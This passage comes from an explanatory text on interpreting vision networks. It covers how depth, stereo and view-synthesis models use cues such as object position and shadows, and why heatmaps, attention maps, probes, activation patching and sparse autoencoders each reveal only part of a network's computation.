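On KITTI, the masks almost always highlighted the area around the vanishing point, where the edges of the road converge. Hu and colleagues suggest that the networks may use the vanishing point, a strong cue to the geometry of a scene, to work out the depth of everything else. They also suggest that training may have given this area extra weight, because it contains the most distant parts of the street, where errors tend to be large in metres.

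The masks can't settle this because each one explains the entire depth map. A pixel near the vanishing point may be in the mask because it affects the estimated distance of a nearby car, or only because the network needs it to estimate the depth there. Separate heatmaps for the car and for the distant road would distinguish these cases. The same problem applies to pixels inside objects, since the network must estimate their depth too.

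A mask shows pixels that are enough for a similar result, like the sufficient sets of patches in Shitole and colleagues' work, but it doesn't show every pixel that affects the output. Hu and Okatani demonstrated the difference with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to produce large errors. The table gives the depth network's error on NYU-v2 as the attack gets stronger. The mask in the second row comes from the image before the attack.

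| Input to the depth network | No attack | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.555 | 1.055 | 1.139 |
| Only the pixels that the mask keeps | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.712 |

Masking the attacked image removed most of the damage, so the attack must have worked mainly through pixels that the mask had marked as unimportant. The network can estimate depth fairly well without these pixels, but when they are present, changing them slightly can nearly double its error. The pixels that the mask kept were not necessarily safe either, since the error again rose above 1 when Hu and Okatani designed an attack against the mask and the depth network together.

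### Changing size and position separately

Van Dijk and de Croon tested the networks by editing photographs. They cut cars and a few other objects out of KITTI images and pasted them into places where a car could stand, such as an empty lane. Each object started at its original size and position, which counted as a relative distance of 1. They then increased this distance in steps of 0.1, up to 3, in three ways. In the control images, both the object's size and its position changed, as they would if a real car drove away. One of the other two sets changed only the position, and the other changed only the size.

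For the car in the worked example, a relative distance of 2 means moving from 20 m to 40 m. The two rules then make these predictions:

| What changes | Height in the picture | Lower edge below the horizon | Size rule | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 pixels | 59.4 pixels | 20 m | 20 m |
| Size and position | 27 pixels | 29.7 pixels | 40 m | 40 m |
| Position only | 54 pixels | 29.7 pixels | 20 m | 40 m |
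| Size only | 27 pixels | 59.4 pixels | 40 m | 20 m |

They first ran the test on MonoDepth, a convolutional network that learned depth from pairs of images taken side by side. The conference version of the paper added the networks SfMLearner and LKVOLearner, which learned from video, and Semodepth, which learned partly from measured depths.

None of the four networks estimated a different distance when only the size changed, but all four gave roughly the right distance when only the position changed. MonoDepth, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner somewhat overestimated it, and Semodepth underestimated it. In the control images, every network except LKVOLearner stayed close to the true relative distance, so the pasting doesn't explain why they failed to respond to size.

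These results fit the position rule well, but they don't show that size has no effect. MonoDepth's estimates varied more when the size stayed fixed than in the control images, so the mismatch had some effect on it. Averaging the two rules would not explain the errors, though, because a network that averaged 20 m and 40 m would give an estimate that was too short, and only Semodepth's estimates were too short.

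Ignoring size in these images is also defensible. A shrunken car with its wheels in the original place looks exactly like a half-sized car at the original distance. Knowing how big real cars are would rule out that reading, but a network may not have learned this. The test also puts the two cues in conflict, so it doesn't show whether a network would use size when position is unavailable, for example when a wall hides the wheels. People use both cues. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment in which the apparent size of cubes affected people's distance estimates, even though they didn't know the cubes' true size and could see other cues.

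The two studies used different networks, so Hu and colleagues' conjecture about size may still hold for theirs. But the masks were weak evidence for it, because a network that uses the position rule could have similar ones. Van Dijk and de Croon also found that MonoDepth estimated distance better for filled shapes than for outlines alone. They suspect that the filling covers background edges that the network could otherwise mistake for the object's outline. If so, the inside of an object would be useful even to a network that ignores the object's size.

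### Tilting the camera

A network that uses position to judge depth needs the location of the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether the networks find the horizon in each picture or treat the camera as fixed. They fitted a line to the estimated depths of the road surface, extended it to the height at which the distance becomes infinite, and compared this estimated horizon with the true one. A slope of 1 between the two would mean that the estimated horizon fully follows the true horizon, and a slope of 0 would mean that it doesn't move with the true horizon at all.

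For MonoDepth on unaltered KITTI images, the slope was 0.60. But the true horizon varied by only about 10 pixels either way in these images, and errors in measuring it could have made the slope look smaller. In a second experiment, van Dijk and de Croon therefore cropped each photograph at different heights, which shifts the horizon by a known amount, up to 30 pixels either way. This imitates a tilt of about 2° to 3°. The slope was 0.71, according to their 2019 preprint, which covers only MonoDepth. The conference version reports that all four networks underestimated both the shift and how far the camera was leaning to one side.

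The cropping also changed the estimated distances to obstacles, even though it left each object's distance from the horizon in the picture unchanged. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore think the networks go by an object's height in the picture rather than its distance from the horizon. For the car in the worked example, a 2° tilt moves the picture by 25 pixels. A network with a slope of 0.71 would account for about 18 of these and miss the other 7. If it applied this partial correction to the car, the position rule would give about 18 m or 23 m, compared with 14 m or 35 m without any correction.

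Hu and colleagues' masks showed that the area around the vanishing point mattered to the networks they studied, but not what the networks used it for. The cropping experiment measures how much of a change in the camera's angle shows up in the depth map, which is directly useful to someone mounting the camera on a different vehicle.

### Objects without a shadow

The position rule should work for any object on the road, but MonoDepth sometimes failed to detect unfamiliar ones. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge or a dog into a street scene, the depth map showed flat road where the object stood.

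They looked for the reason by changing one property of the images at a time. Removing colour raised MonoDepth's average relative error only slightly, from 0.124 to 0.130. The error rose to 0.244 when every object was a flat patch in the average colour of its kind, which removed the texture. The network also detected black triangles pasted onto the road and used their lowest point to estimate their depth, so a familiar shape was not necessary.

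The network still detected a car when its centre was missing, but not when its sides or bottom edge were missing. With only the bottom edge missing, it detected the two sides as separate thin objects. Van Dijk and de Croon suspected that the dark bottom edge was the important part, because almost every car in KITTI has a shadow underneath. They drew shapes with bottom edges of different brightness and thickness on 60 backgrounds. On average, a completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance to within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not have this effect, even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly.

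Finally, they drew a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, and MonoDepth detected both. The fridge appeared in the depth map only up to the gap between its doors.

A heatmap might well have highlighted the lower edge of a car. But it would not have shown whether the network responded to the edge's darkness, contrast or shape, or that an object without a dark lower edge could disappear from the depth map. An engineer who knows that the network depends on a dark edge would know to test it on pale objects and in light that casts no shadows.

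### Cues in current models

The networks in the 2019 studies were convolutional, and each learned from a narrow range of scenes. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that their networks relied on position either because the training images varied too little or because of the way convolutional networks work. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes how researchers now train large models on vast and varied collections of images so that they work on many kinds of scene. Many of these models are transformers rather than convolutional networks. The 2019 findings therefore may not apply to these newer models.

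Depth Anything V2 is one of the best-known current models. According to *Depth Anything with Any Prior* (2025), the first Depth Anything learned from a huge number of unlabelled photographs, and the second version added precise computer-generated images to handle fine details, reflections and transparent objects. Both mainly estimate relative depth, meaning how distances in a scene compare, rather than distances in metres.

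Depth Pro estimates distances in metres. According to *Zero-Shot Monocular Depth Estimation for Visual Perception in Lower-Limb Prostheses* (2026), the model has a separate part that estimates the focal length. Both distance rules depend on focal length. If someone photographs the car in the worked example with twice the focal length, h and y both double. A network that still assumed a focal length of 720 pixels would estimate 10 m under either rule.

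Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, examined which cues are represented inside 20 large vision models. They used probes, which are small models trained to read a particular quantity from a network's activations, while the network itself stays unchanged. Each of their six tasks corresponds to a cue:

| Cue | What the probe has to find out |
|---|---|
| Position | Where the horizon line is |
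| Size | Which of two objects is larger in reality |
| Occlusion | Whether something partly hides an object |
| Perspective | Where the vanishing point is |
| Shading | Whether a shadow belongs to an object |
| Texture | Which of two regions on a textured surface is closer |

Depth Anything V2 had the best average score. DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled photographs, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were in the top five, although neither had learned from measured depths. CLIP came last. No model was among the best at every task, and most of the models trained on single images were relatively weak on texture. DUSt3R and two other models trained on several views did better on texture, possibly because they had seen the same surfaces from different angles during training.

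A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it to estimate depth. Danier and colleagues therefore say only that Depth Anything V2 may use such cues. The size task also tests only part of the size rule. A network that encodes that a lorry is larger than a car has the knowledge the rule requires and could do well on the task, but it might still ignore size and use their positions in the image to estimate both distances.

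Across the 20 models, scores on the cue tasks rose with accuracy at estimating depth, which suggests that the cues matter. The scores had little relation to accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs, so they are less likely to simply measure how good a model is in general. But a model could learn both to represent these cues and to estimate depth without using the cues to estimate depth.

Danier and colleagues also trained DINOv2 further on the cue tasks and combined its new activations with the original ones. With the combination, estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 88.5% of pixels in NYU-v2, up from 87.8% with the original activations alone. Adding random noise instead of the new activations gave 87.6%. These results suggest that information related to the cues can help with estimating depth, though the gain was small and the new activations alone did slightly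 worse than the originals, at 87.1%. Some images in the size task came from NYU-v2, but the combined activations also gave a small improvement on a separate set of photographs.

In *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023) tested depth-estimation methods with an adapted experiment on human depth perception. Average accuracy was about 77%, and some methods did much better. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that the methods can pick up cues such as relative size. Their result suggests that some depth networks respond to size, in contrast to van Dijk and de Croon's result with pasted cars, although the two experiments measured different things.

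*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) tested current models on images that create a false impression of depth and found that the images consistently fooled them. This is good evidence that the models use cues within the picture, since those cues make the images misleading. It doesn't show how much weight a model gives each cue. The paper proposes combining these cues with depth computed by matching points between two views.

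Camera angle also remains a concern. According to *Zero-Shot Monocular Depth Estimation for Visual Perception in Lower-Limb Prostheses*, current models' performance is largely unexplored for the unusual viewpoints of leg-mounted cameras. A camera on a walking person's leg would swing through much more than the 2° in the worked example. A model that relied on a fixed horizon could therefore make large errors at every step, which a model that located the horizon in each image might avoid.

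*Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026) tests explanations for the errors of Depth Anything V2, such as that a region has too little texture, contains a reflection or lies on the boundary of an object. For each region, it measures properties such as local contrast and the size of any jump in depth, then computes a score for each explanation k:

score of k = σ(wₖ·z + bₖ) / τₖ

Here z contains the measurements relevant to that explanation, wₖ and bₖ are numbers learned from 8,209 regions, σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1, and τₖ is a threshold. The method chooses the explanation with the highest score, or labels the region ambiguous if no score reaches 1. The measurements leave out the region's vertical position in the picture, because including it would let the method label a region a plain wall or ceiling based on where it is, without checking whether it has any texture.

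These scores link errors to measurable properties of a region, which a heatmap does not do. But they don't identify the rule the network used. The network might misjudge the depth of a blank wall because it can't find the wall's lower edge, because the wall has no texture to compare, or for some other reason. To tell these apart, someone could add texture or a visible lower edge to the wall, one at a time, and see which change corrects the estimated depth.

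## Why do heatmaps say little about networks that combine several views?

A network given two photographs of a scene can use a point's shift between them to work out its distance, without relying on cues such as an object's height in the picture. This shift is a relation between two positions, whereas a heatmap scores each position separately.

### Distance from two cameras

Suppose two identical cameras stand side by side, B metres apart, and face the same way. A scene point lies Z metres ahead and X metres to the right of the left camera. With columns counted from the image centre, the point appears in column fX/Z of the left image and column f(X − B)/Z of the right image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The difference between the columns is the disparity, d = fB/Z, so the distance is

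Z = fB / d

If the focal length f is 720 pixels and the cameras are 0.54 m apart, a disparity of 20 pixels means a distance of 720 × 0.54 / 20 = 19.4 m, and a disparity of 19 pixels means 20.5 m. A heatmap for the estimated distance would mark the point in the left image and its counterpart in the right image. Between the two cases, one of these marks moves by a single pixel, which is too little to see in a map made of patches 14 or 16 pixels wide. A single pixel matters even more for distant objects, since a disparity of 8 pixels means 48.6 m and 7 pixels means 55.5 m.

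Someone could measure the shift between the two bright spots on a perfectly sharp map and put it into the formula, but the network may not have calculated the car's distance that way. It might have estimated the distance from each photograph separately, using the height at which the wheels touch the road, and averaged the results. The car would be bright in both images with either method.

Shifting the whole right image 5 pixels to the left would distinguish these networks. The disparity rises from 20 to 25 pixels, so a network that uses disparity should estimate 15.6 m. A network that averages two single-image estimates should still give about 19.4 m, because the car's size and height in the picture haven't changed.

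### Why a match must lie on a line

To measure a shift, a network first has to find a correspondence, which is a pair of points in two images that show the same point of the scene. If the cameras are side by side, the matching point is always in the same row. Otherwise it can be in a different row, but it still has to lie on a particular line.

A pixel in the first image fixes a direction from the first camera but not a distance, so the scene point could be anywhere along that ray. In the second image, this ray appears as a straight line, called the epipolar line, and the matching pixel must lie on it. Its position on the line depends on how far away the scene point is.

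To write this as a formula, let x = (u, v, 1) stand for the point in column u and row v. A match between x₁ in the first image and x₂ in the second satisfies

x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

where F is a 3 by 3 table of numbers called the fundamental matrix. Multiplying F by x₁ gives three numbers a, b and c, and the constraint becomes au₂ + bv₂ + c = 0, the equation of a line in the second image. The matrix depends only on the cameras:

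F = K₂⁻ᵀ [t]ₓ R K₁⁻¹

K₁ and K₂ hold the cameras' internal properties, such as focal length. R is the rotation from one camera to the other, t is the shift between them, and [t]ₓ is the matrix that computes a cross product with t. F does not depend on the scene, so the same matrix applies to every pair of matching points.

For the side-by-side cameras, the constraint reduces to v₁ − v₂ = 0, so the match is in the same row. If the second camera is straight ahead of the first, the constraint becomes u₁v₂ − v₁u₂ = 0, and each match lies on the line through the image centre and the original point.

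A correct match lies on its epipolar line whether or not the network uses this constraint, so a bright spot there on the heatmap could also come from a network that just picks the most similar patch. One could test this by adding an identical copy of the object away from the line and checking whether the network confuses the two.

The camera positions depend on many matches at once. F has nine entries, but its overall scale doesn't matter, so eight matches are generally enough to determine it. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight-point algorithm, a classical method based on this fact. If a network estimated the camera positions from eight matches, a heatmap could show eight bright spots in each photograph. There are 40,320 ways to pair those spots, and the heatmap doesn't show which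 one the network used.

### Rendering a new viewpoint

In view synthesis, a network receives a few photographs of a scene and renders it from a new viewpoint. Older methods rely on an explicit description of the scene. Some blend the photographs using rough geometry. Others first fit a 3D representation to the scene, such as a neural radiance field, which gives a colour and density for each point in space, or a cloud of coloured blobs called Gaussians. A fixed formula then turns the representation into an image.

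*LVSM* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out both the 3D representation and the formula. Its transformer receives patches of the source photographs and six numbers per pixel that describe the line of sight from the camera through that pixel. For the new view, it receives only the lines of sight and produces the colours. On RealEstate10K, a collection of video clips of indoor and outdoor scenes, its colours matched the real photographs more closely than those of the best earlier method, which used Gaussians. The improvement was 1.6 decibels, or about 30% less squared error.

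The network has no built-in notion of depth, so it is unclear how it finds the colours. Suppose two source photographs show a red door, and a pixel in the new view shows a point on that door. The network could find the pixel's colour in at least four ways, and each would require a different test.

| What the network might do | A test for it |
|---|---|
| Copy the colour from one photograph after checking it against the other | Darken the door slightly in one photograph. The new view should show all of the change or none of it. |
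| Blend the colours from both photographs | Make the same change. The new view should show part of it. |
| Work out the door's depth, then look up the colour | Find the activations that represent depth and alter them. The door should move in the new view. |
| Recognise a door and fill in a likely colour | Give the door a very unusual pattern in both photographs. The new view should show something more ordinary. |

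With any of the four methods, the heatmap could highlight the door in both photographs. A sharp heatmap might distinguish pure copying from blending, because a copied colour depends on only one photograph. But if the network compares the photographs to decide what to copy, the heatmap will highlight both. The network can also combine the methods, for example by working out the depth and then blending.

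### What researchers have found in view-synthesis networks

Little is known about which of these methods such networks use. Jin and colleagues observed that LVSM often works with a single photograph, and they take this as a sign that it understands depth and doesn't merely interpolate between views. With one photograph, there is no second view to match or blend, but the network could still choose a colour without first working out a depth, and it may work differently when it has several photographs.

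LVSM reportedly produces noisy, flickering patterns in regions that none of the photographs show. Its good results therefore probably don't come from filling in large unseen areas with what it learned in training, though that learning may still help it fill small gaps.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Less You Depend, The More You Learn*, built a similar network that doesn't need camera positions as input. As evidence that it had learned about 3D structure, they tested how well its internal features identify matching points across views. For views up to 15° apart, it scored 31.9, compared with 36.8 for DINOv2, the transformer trained on unlabelled photographs. For views 30° to 60° apart, it scored 18.0 and DINOv2 scored 17.9. However, the network uses DINOv2 to process its input patches, so much of this ability may come from DINOv2.

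In the most informative experiment, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Extending a Large View Synthesis Model for Multi-view Panoptic Segmentation*) chose one patch of the new view from Wang, Li and colleagues' network and computed a gradient heatmap over the source photographs. The heatmap highlighted the places that showed the same part of the scene as that patch.

They then replaced the photographs with images in which each object had a flat colour that served as a code. Each code had three digits, one per colour channel, so 101 meant that red and blue were on and green was off. The camera information still came from the original photographs. The heatmaps still highlighted similar places.

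The network also carried the codes over to the new view. It blended them into values near 0.5 at the boundaries between objects, and Ryu and colleagues left these unlabelled. The resulting labels overlapped with the correct regions about as well as those from a method that builds an explicit 3D representation (0.595 versus 0.589 out of 1).

This is good evidence that the network copies or blends values from the source images. It was trained only on photographs, so it could not have learned which code a chair usually has. But the heatmaps alone wouldn't have revealed this copying or blending, since they looked much the same whether the network was transferring a wood texture or an arbitrary code.

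Ryu and colleagues conclude that the network finds matches from the camera positions, not from the content of the images. This can't be the whole explanation, because camera positions only narrow a match down to a line. To find the right place on the line, the network also needs information about depth, which it might get from the objects' outlines in the coded images. The labels are also a lenient test of matching, because a label is still correct if the network takes a code from the wrong part of the right chair.

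### Moving a camera path to another scene

A network can render convincing views without representing the camera's position the way people assume. *RayZer* (2025) introduces a view-synthesis network that learns its own descriptions of camera positions from images, and reports that these don't exactly match the real positions. In *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025) tested whether such descriptions capture camera movement by using those from one video to render another scene. If they do, the camera should move the same way in both.

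For RayZer and the earlier network RUST, the movement changed from scene to scene. Mitchel and colleagues conclude that the supposed positions encode how to interpolate between the source photographs. For example, one might mean "30% of the way from the first photograph to the second", which gives the right view in the original scene but a different movement in a scene where the two photographs are farther apart. A heatmap could highlight the same matching regions in both scenes.

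This criticism doesn't apply to LVSM, which receives the real camera positions. Mitchel and colleagues extend it to Wang, Li and colleagues' network, but there is some evidence against this. Wang, Li and colleagues added a linear formula that converts real camera positions into the network's own descriptions, and trained the system further on 1,202 scenes. The quality of the rendered views fell only from 28.8 to 28.4 decibels. A single formula for all scenes would work poorly if the descriptions meant something different in each one, though the extra training may have changed what they meant.

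### What attention maps add

Attention maps are a kind of heatmap that shows how strongly each patch draws on every other patch. They have one number per pair of patches, so they can show which spot in one photograph goes with which spot in another. In an attention head, each patch i has a list of numbers called a query, and each patch j has a key and a value. The head computes

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √m)

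outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where m is the length of the query and key lists. The softmax turns the comparisons between queries and keys into positive weights that add up to 1. An attention map displays these weights A. It doesn't display the values v, which are the information that the head actually moves.

The maps are especially striking in VGGT, a transformer that estimates camera positions and depth from a set of photographs in one pass. Its global attention layers let every patch draw on the patches of all the photographs. Ten photographs of 294 by 518 pixels have 7,770 patches, or about 60 million pairs for each head. In *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers*, Wang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found that only a small fraction of these pairs have a weight noticeably above zero, and that the strongest ones link matching points in different photographs.

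Wang, Schmidt and colleagues used this finding to make VGGT more than three times faster, with little effect on accuracy, by skipping blocks of pairs that were likely to have low weights. The weights are therefore a good guide to which connections the network can do without. They also hypothesize that the layers together search exhaustively for correspondences.

VGGT has 24 global attention layers with 16 heads each, and the attention maps differ from layer to layer. Bratulić and colleagues found the strongest matching roughly between layers 10 and 16, while some early layers link parts that merely look alike, such as the legs of two different chairs. *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (2026) reports that attention clearly concentrates on the matching place in layer 22 but not in layers 21 or 23, and uses layer 22 to check whether two photographs overlap. In the layer examined in *What VGGT Knows About Overlap*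 (2026), attention in the second photograph becomes diffuse when the two don't overlap. Attention maps work well for this check because it only requires knowing whether the network has found a match.

Direct links between patches may also be unnecessary in some layers. In a newer version of the network, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced a quarter of the global attention layers with layers in which only 16 extra units per photograph exchange information across views. This caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but replacing all of the global layers reduced accuracy considerably.

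Matches also seem to matter for generating new views. *CAMEO* (2025) examined diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and found that match-like attention develops during training and correlates strongly with the quality of the generated views. Training the attention directly on correct matches improved the results. Without this training, the matches became unreliable when the camera rotated far between views.

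### What attention weights leave out

The same attention map can accompany different outputs. Suppose a patch gives a weight of 0.9 to its match in the other photograph and 0.1 to some other patch. If the values at those two patches are brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.3, the head outputs 0.75, which could help to colour a new view. If they are column numbers, a later layer could use the output to compute a disparity. If they are 0 and 5, the output is 0.5 and comes entirely from the patch with the low weight.

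Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Representation Ambiguity in Feedforward Novel View Synthesis Transformer via Semantic-Spatial Decoupling*, built a version of LVSM in which one attention map deliberately moves two kinds of information. Each patch has one set of values for its appearance and another for the geometry of its lines of sight. The same weights apply to both:

output = (A × appearance values, A × geometry values)

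(This leaves out a further weighted sum applied to each part.) On RealEstate10K, separating the two raised the score from 26.1 to 26.7 decibels. Someone who looked only at A would not know that it was moving two different things, or which of them affected a given pixel.

Attention can even fall on a region whose content is hidden. Bratulić and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with white squares and checked whether VGGT's heads still linked the covered patches to their matches. About half of the heads that had found the match before still did. The researchers interpret this as the network inferring the hidden content, but a head might instead be passing on the patch's position or information from its surroundings. The attention map doesn't show which.

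A head's effect on the output also depends on what happens to the information after the head moves it. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores, because this ignores the values and all the other layers. They also criticise attention rollout, a popular method that averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting maps across layers. For a classifier, rollout gives the same map whichever label is being explained. It doesn't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it, so two contributions that cancel out can both look important.

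Rather than rely on maps alone, Bratulić and colleagues switched off match-like heads in VGGT, DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3, which made the estimated geometry much worse. They caution that this doesn't prove matching alone is responsible, because the same heads may also do other things.

Chefer and colleagues' method combines attention with gradients and with relevance scores passed back through all the layers. It produces different maps for different labels and removes negative contributions. But it gives each patch a single number, so it doesn't show whether the network used that patch's colour, its position or something else.

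## What methods describe the computation inside a network?

A heatmap relates pixels to an output without describing the computation between them. Other methods directly examine the network's weights and internal activations. Some of these can show how a network combines two features, which no heatmap in the earlier examples could do.

### Reading the weights

In a convolutional network, the weights spell out each unit's calculation. A unit has one weight for every feature map k in the layer before it and every position (u, v) in a small window:

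activation = ReLU( Σ w(k, u, v) × a(k, u, v) + bias )

Here a(k, u, v) is how strongly feature k is present at position (u, v), and the sum runs over all features and positions. If we know what each feature map detects, we can read from the weights which features raise or lower the unit's activation, and where in the window they do so.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read weights this way in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. In layer mixed4c, they found a unit that detects cars. Windows in the upper part of its receptive field excite it, as do wheels in the lower part.

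A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this amounts to a rule. Suppose the field has only two halves, the bias is −2, and the weights are as follows:

| Feature | Weight in the upper half | Weight in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |

An ordinary car, with windows above wheels, gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. Windows alone in the upper half give 2 − 2 = 0, and so do wheels alone in the lower half. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 2 = −4, which ReLU turns into 0. The unit therefore computes an "and" that also requires the right arrangement. If the bias were 0, wheels alone would activate it.

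A heatmap of the ordinary car could highlight the same windows and wheels, but we couldn't use it to predict how the detector would respond to an upside-down car. We can predict that from the weights, and also that a picture full of loose wheels would not activate this simplified detector. In the BagNets described earlier, by contrast, every wheel adds evidence.

Olah and colleagues examined curve detectors in more detail. These units, in the earlier layer mixed3b, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each detects one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each unit to a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along that path. Weights from detectors of the opposite orientation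 are negative. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation each unit detects.

Olah and colleagues combined seven kinds of evidence to check that these units detect curves. They generated images that activate a unit strongly, looked at the photographs that activate it most, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated photographs until the detector for the next orientation took over. They also read the rule for detecting curves from the weights and found that later units use the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights by hand according to their understanding of the rule, and the handmade units behaved much like the originals. If they had misunderstood the rule, these units would probably have behaved differently. Olah and colleagues don't rule out that something other than a curve occasionally activates the detectors, and they don't know what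 many of the smaller weights do.

Weights can also show that a network computes an "or". InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths over several layers, and each path inhibits the other. Later units respond to heads facing either direction. The network could have used a simpler rule that accepts eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

This method depends on knowing what each unit detects, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units each respond to five things, the weight between them could represent any of 25 connections. In the layer after the car detector, the network has no separate car unit and instead spreads the car feature across units that mainly detect dogs, which makes those units polysemantic too.

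Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They believe it lets a network represent more features than it has units, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. In a transformer, how strongly patches are linked also changes with every image, so the fixed weights only partly describe the computation.

### Training a probe

Someone who sees a bright car in a heatmap can't tell whether the network has represented the car's distance, its size or only its presence. A probe can test whether one of these quantities is readable from the activations, as in the earlier tests for depth cues. Training and checking one takes three steps:

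1. Run the network on many images for which the quantity y is known, and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Train a small model g to predict the quantity from the activations, by minimising the average of (g(h) − y)².
3. Measure how accurate g is on new images.

Repeating this for every layer shows where in the network the quantity becomes readable. Bratulić and colleagues used such probes to recover the fundamental matrix from DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3.

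If the probe is too powerful, it may work out the quantity itself from raw information in the activations. In *Understanding multi-view transformers*, Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025) probed DUSt3R, a transformer that takes two photographs and outputs pointmaps, which give the 3D position of the scene point behind every pixel. To guard against this problem, they gave each probe the activations of only one patch. Working out how the two cameras stand relative to each other requires comparing many patches, so a probe that gets the 3D positions right must be relying on comparisons the network has already made.

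Each probe was a five-layer network, trained for 12 hours on 100,000 computer-generated images. Probes that could compute only a weighted sum produced less clear pointmaps, but using more than five layers did not improve the results further. This is some evidence that the information came from DUSt3R and not from the probe's own calculation.

A probe can also fail because it is trained to output the right information in the wrong form. Stary and colleagues trained some probes to output distances in metres. At the last decoder block, the average relative error of these distances was 0.149 even after correcting for overall scale, compared with 0.038 for distances taken from the probed pointmaps. The researchers think this is because DUSt3R's activations do not record a scene's absolute scale.

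As with the depth cues, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. To see how the two can come apart, take the car from the earlier depth example, 20 m away, and a network with two internal units. Unit s holds the car's height in the picture, and unit p holds how far its lower edge lies below the horizon, both in pixels. The network's output is

Z = 1188 / p

which is the position rule for a focal length of 720 pixels and a camera 1.65 m above the road. A probe can read the car's height from s without any error, but the estimated distance does not depend on s at all. The unit may exist because the network needs it for another output, such as the type of vehicle.

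### Changing what is inside

Interventions answer the question that a probe leaves open. A researcher changes an internal activation, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares the output with that of the unaltered network. In the small network above, a car at 20 m gives s = 54 and p = 59.4, and a car at 40 m gives s = 27 and p = 29.7. Suppose that the average of p over many photographs is 39.6. Starting from the photograph of the car at 20 m, different interventions give these results:

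| Intervention | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| None | 20 m |
| Replace s with its average | 20 m |
| Replace p with its average | 30 m |
| Copy s from the run on the car at 40 m | 20 m |
| Copy p from the run on the car at 40 m | 40 m |

Replacing an activation with its average is a form of ablation, which removes the information the activation carries about this particular image. If the output changes, the network was using that information. Another common form sets the activation to zero. In this example, that would make the estimated distance infinite, and p is never zero for a real car on the road. An average is usually closer to the values the rest of the network normally receives.

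Copying an activation from a second run is called activation patching. It is a more specific test than ablation, because we can predict the new output from the second photograph. Copying p moves the estimate all the way to 40 m, so p carries everything the network uses to distinguish the two distances. If the second photograph shows a different car on a different road, a change in the output could have many causes. Van Dijk and de Croon's pasted cars would make good pairs, because only the size or only the position changes. Patching could then show which parts of the network carry information about position.

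Attention knockout switches off chosen links between patches. The attention head in the earlier example gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch with the value 0.8 and a weight of 0.1 to a patch with the value 0.3, so its output is 0.75. Setting the larger weight to zero reduces the output to 0.03. Removing the link before the softmax instead raises the remaining weight to 1, which gives an output of 0.3. The comparisons differ because the first method also shrinks the head's output, while the second sends all of its attention to the remaining patch. Either method can show whether the final result depended on the link.

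Stary and colleagues used a knockout to test whether a few patches in DUSt3R store the relative camera position and pass it on. Four of the twelve heads in one layer had suggested this by drawing on the same few patches almost regardless of which patch they were processing. Switching off the influence of these patches in those heads left the reconstruction almost unchanged. They take this as a sign that the patches don't play that role, though they tried it on only one pair of photographs.

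A result like this could also occur because the network has more than one route for the same information. For example, the output of the earlier "or" network falls only when someone removes both the ear and the tail. To rule out a second route, researchers have to intervene on several components at once, and the number of combinations quickly becomes as large as it was for pixels.

### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

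Altering a single unit gives unclear results if the unit detects both dogs and cars. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by describing the activations with a new, much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For the activations h of one patch, it computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The list z has many more entries than h. The first term of the objective keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to the original activations, and the second penalises active features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives essentially this objective for the patches of a vision transformer.

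Each feature's column in W_d is a fixed pattern of activity across the network's units, and zᵢ measures how much of that pattern is present. For example, suppose a layer has two units and represents a car by activating them in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. A photograph of a car gives the activations (1.2, 1.6). If the autoencoder has one feature per unit, it represents these activations as 1.2 of the first feature plus 1.6 of the second, for a penalty of 2.8λ. If it has a feature with the pattern (0.6, 0.8), it uses 2 of that feature, for a penalty of only 2λ. Training therefore favours a "car" feature, although neither unit represents cars by itself. All patterns must have the same length. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by using long patterns with small values of z.

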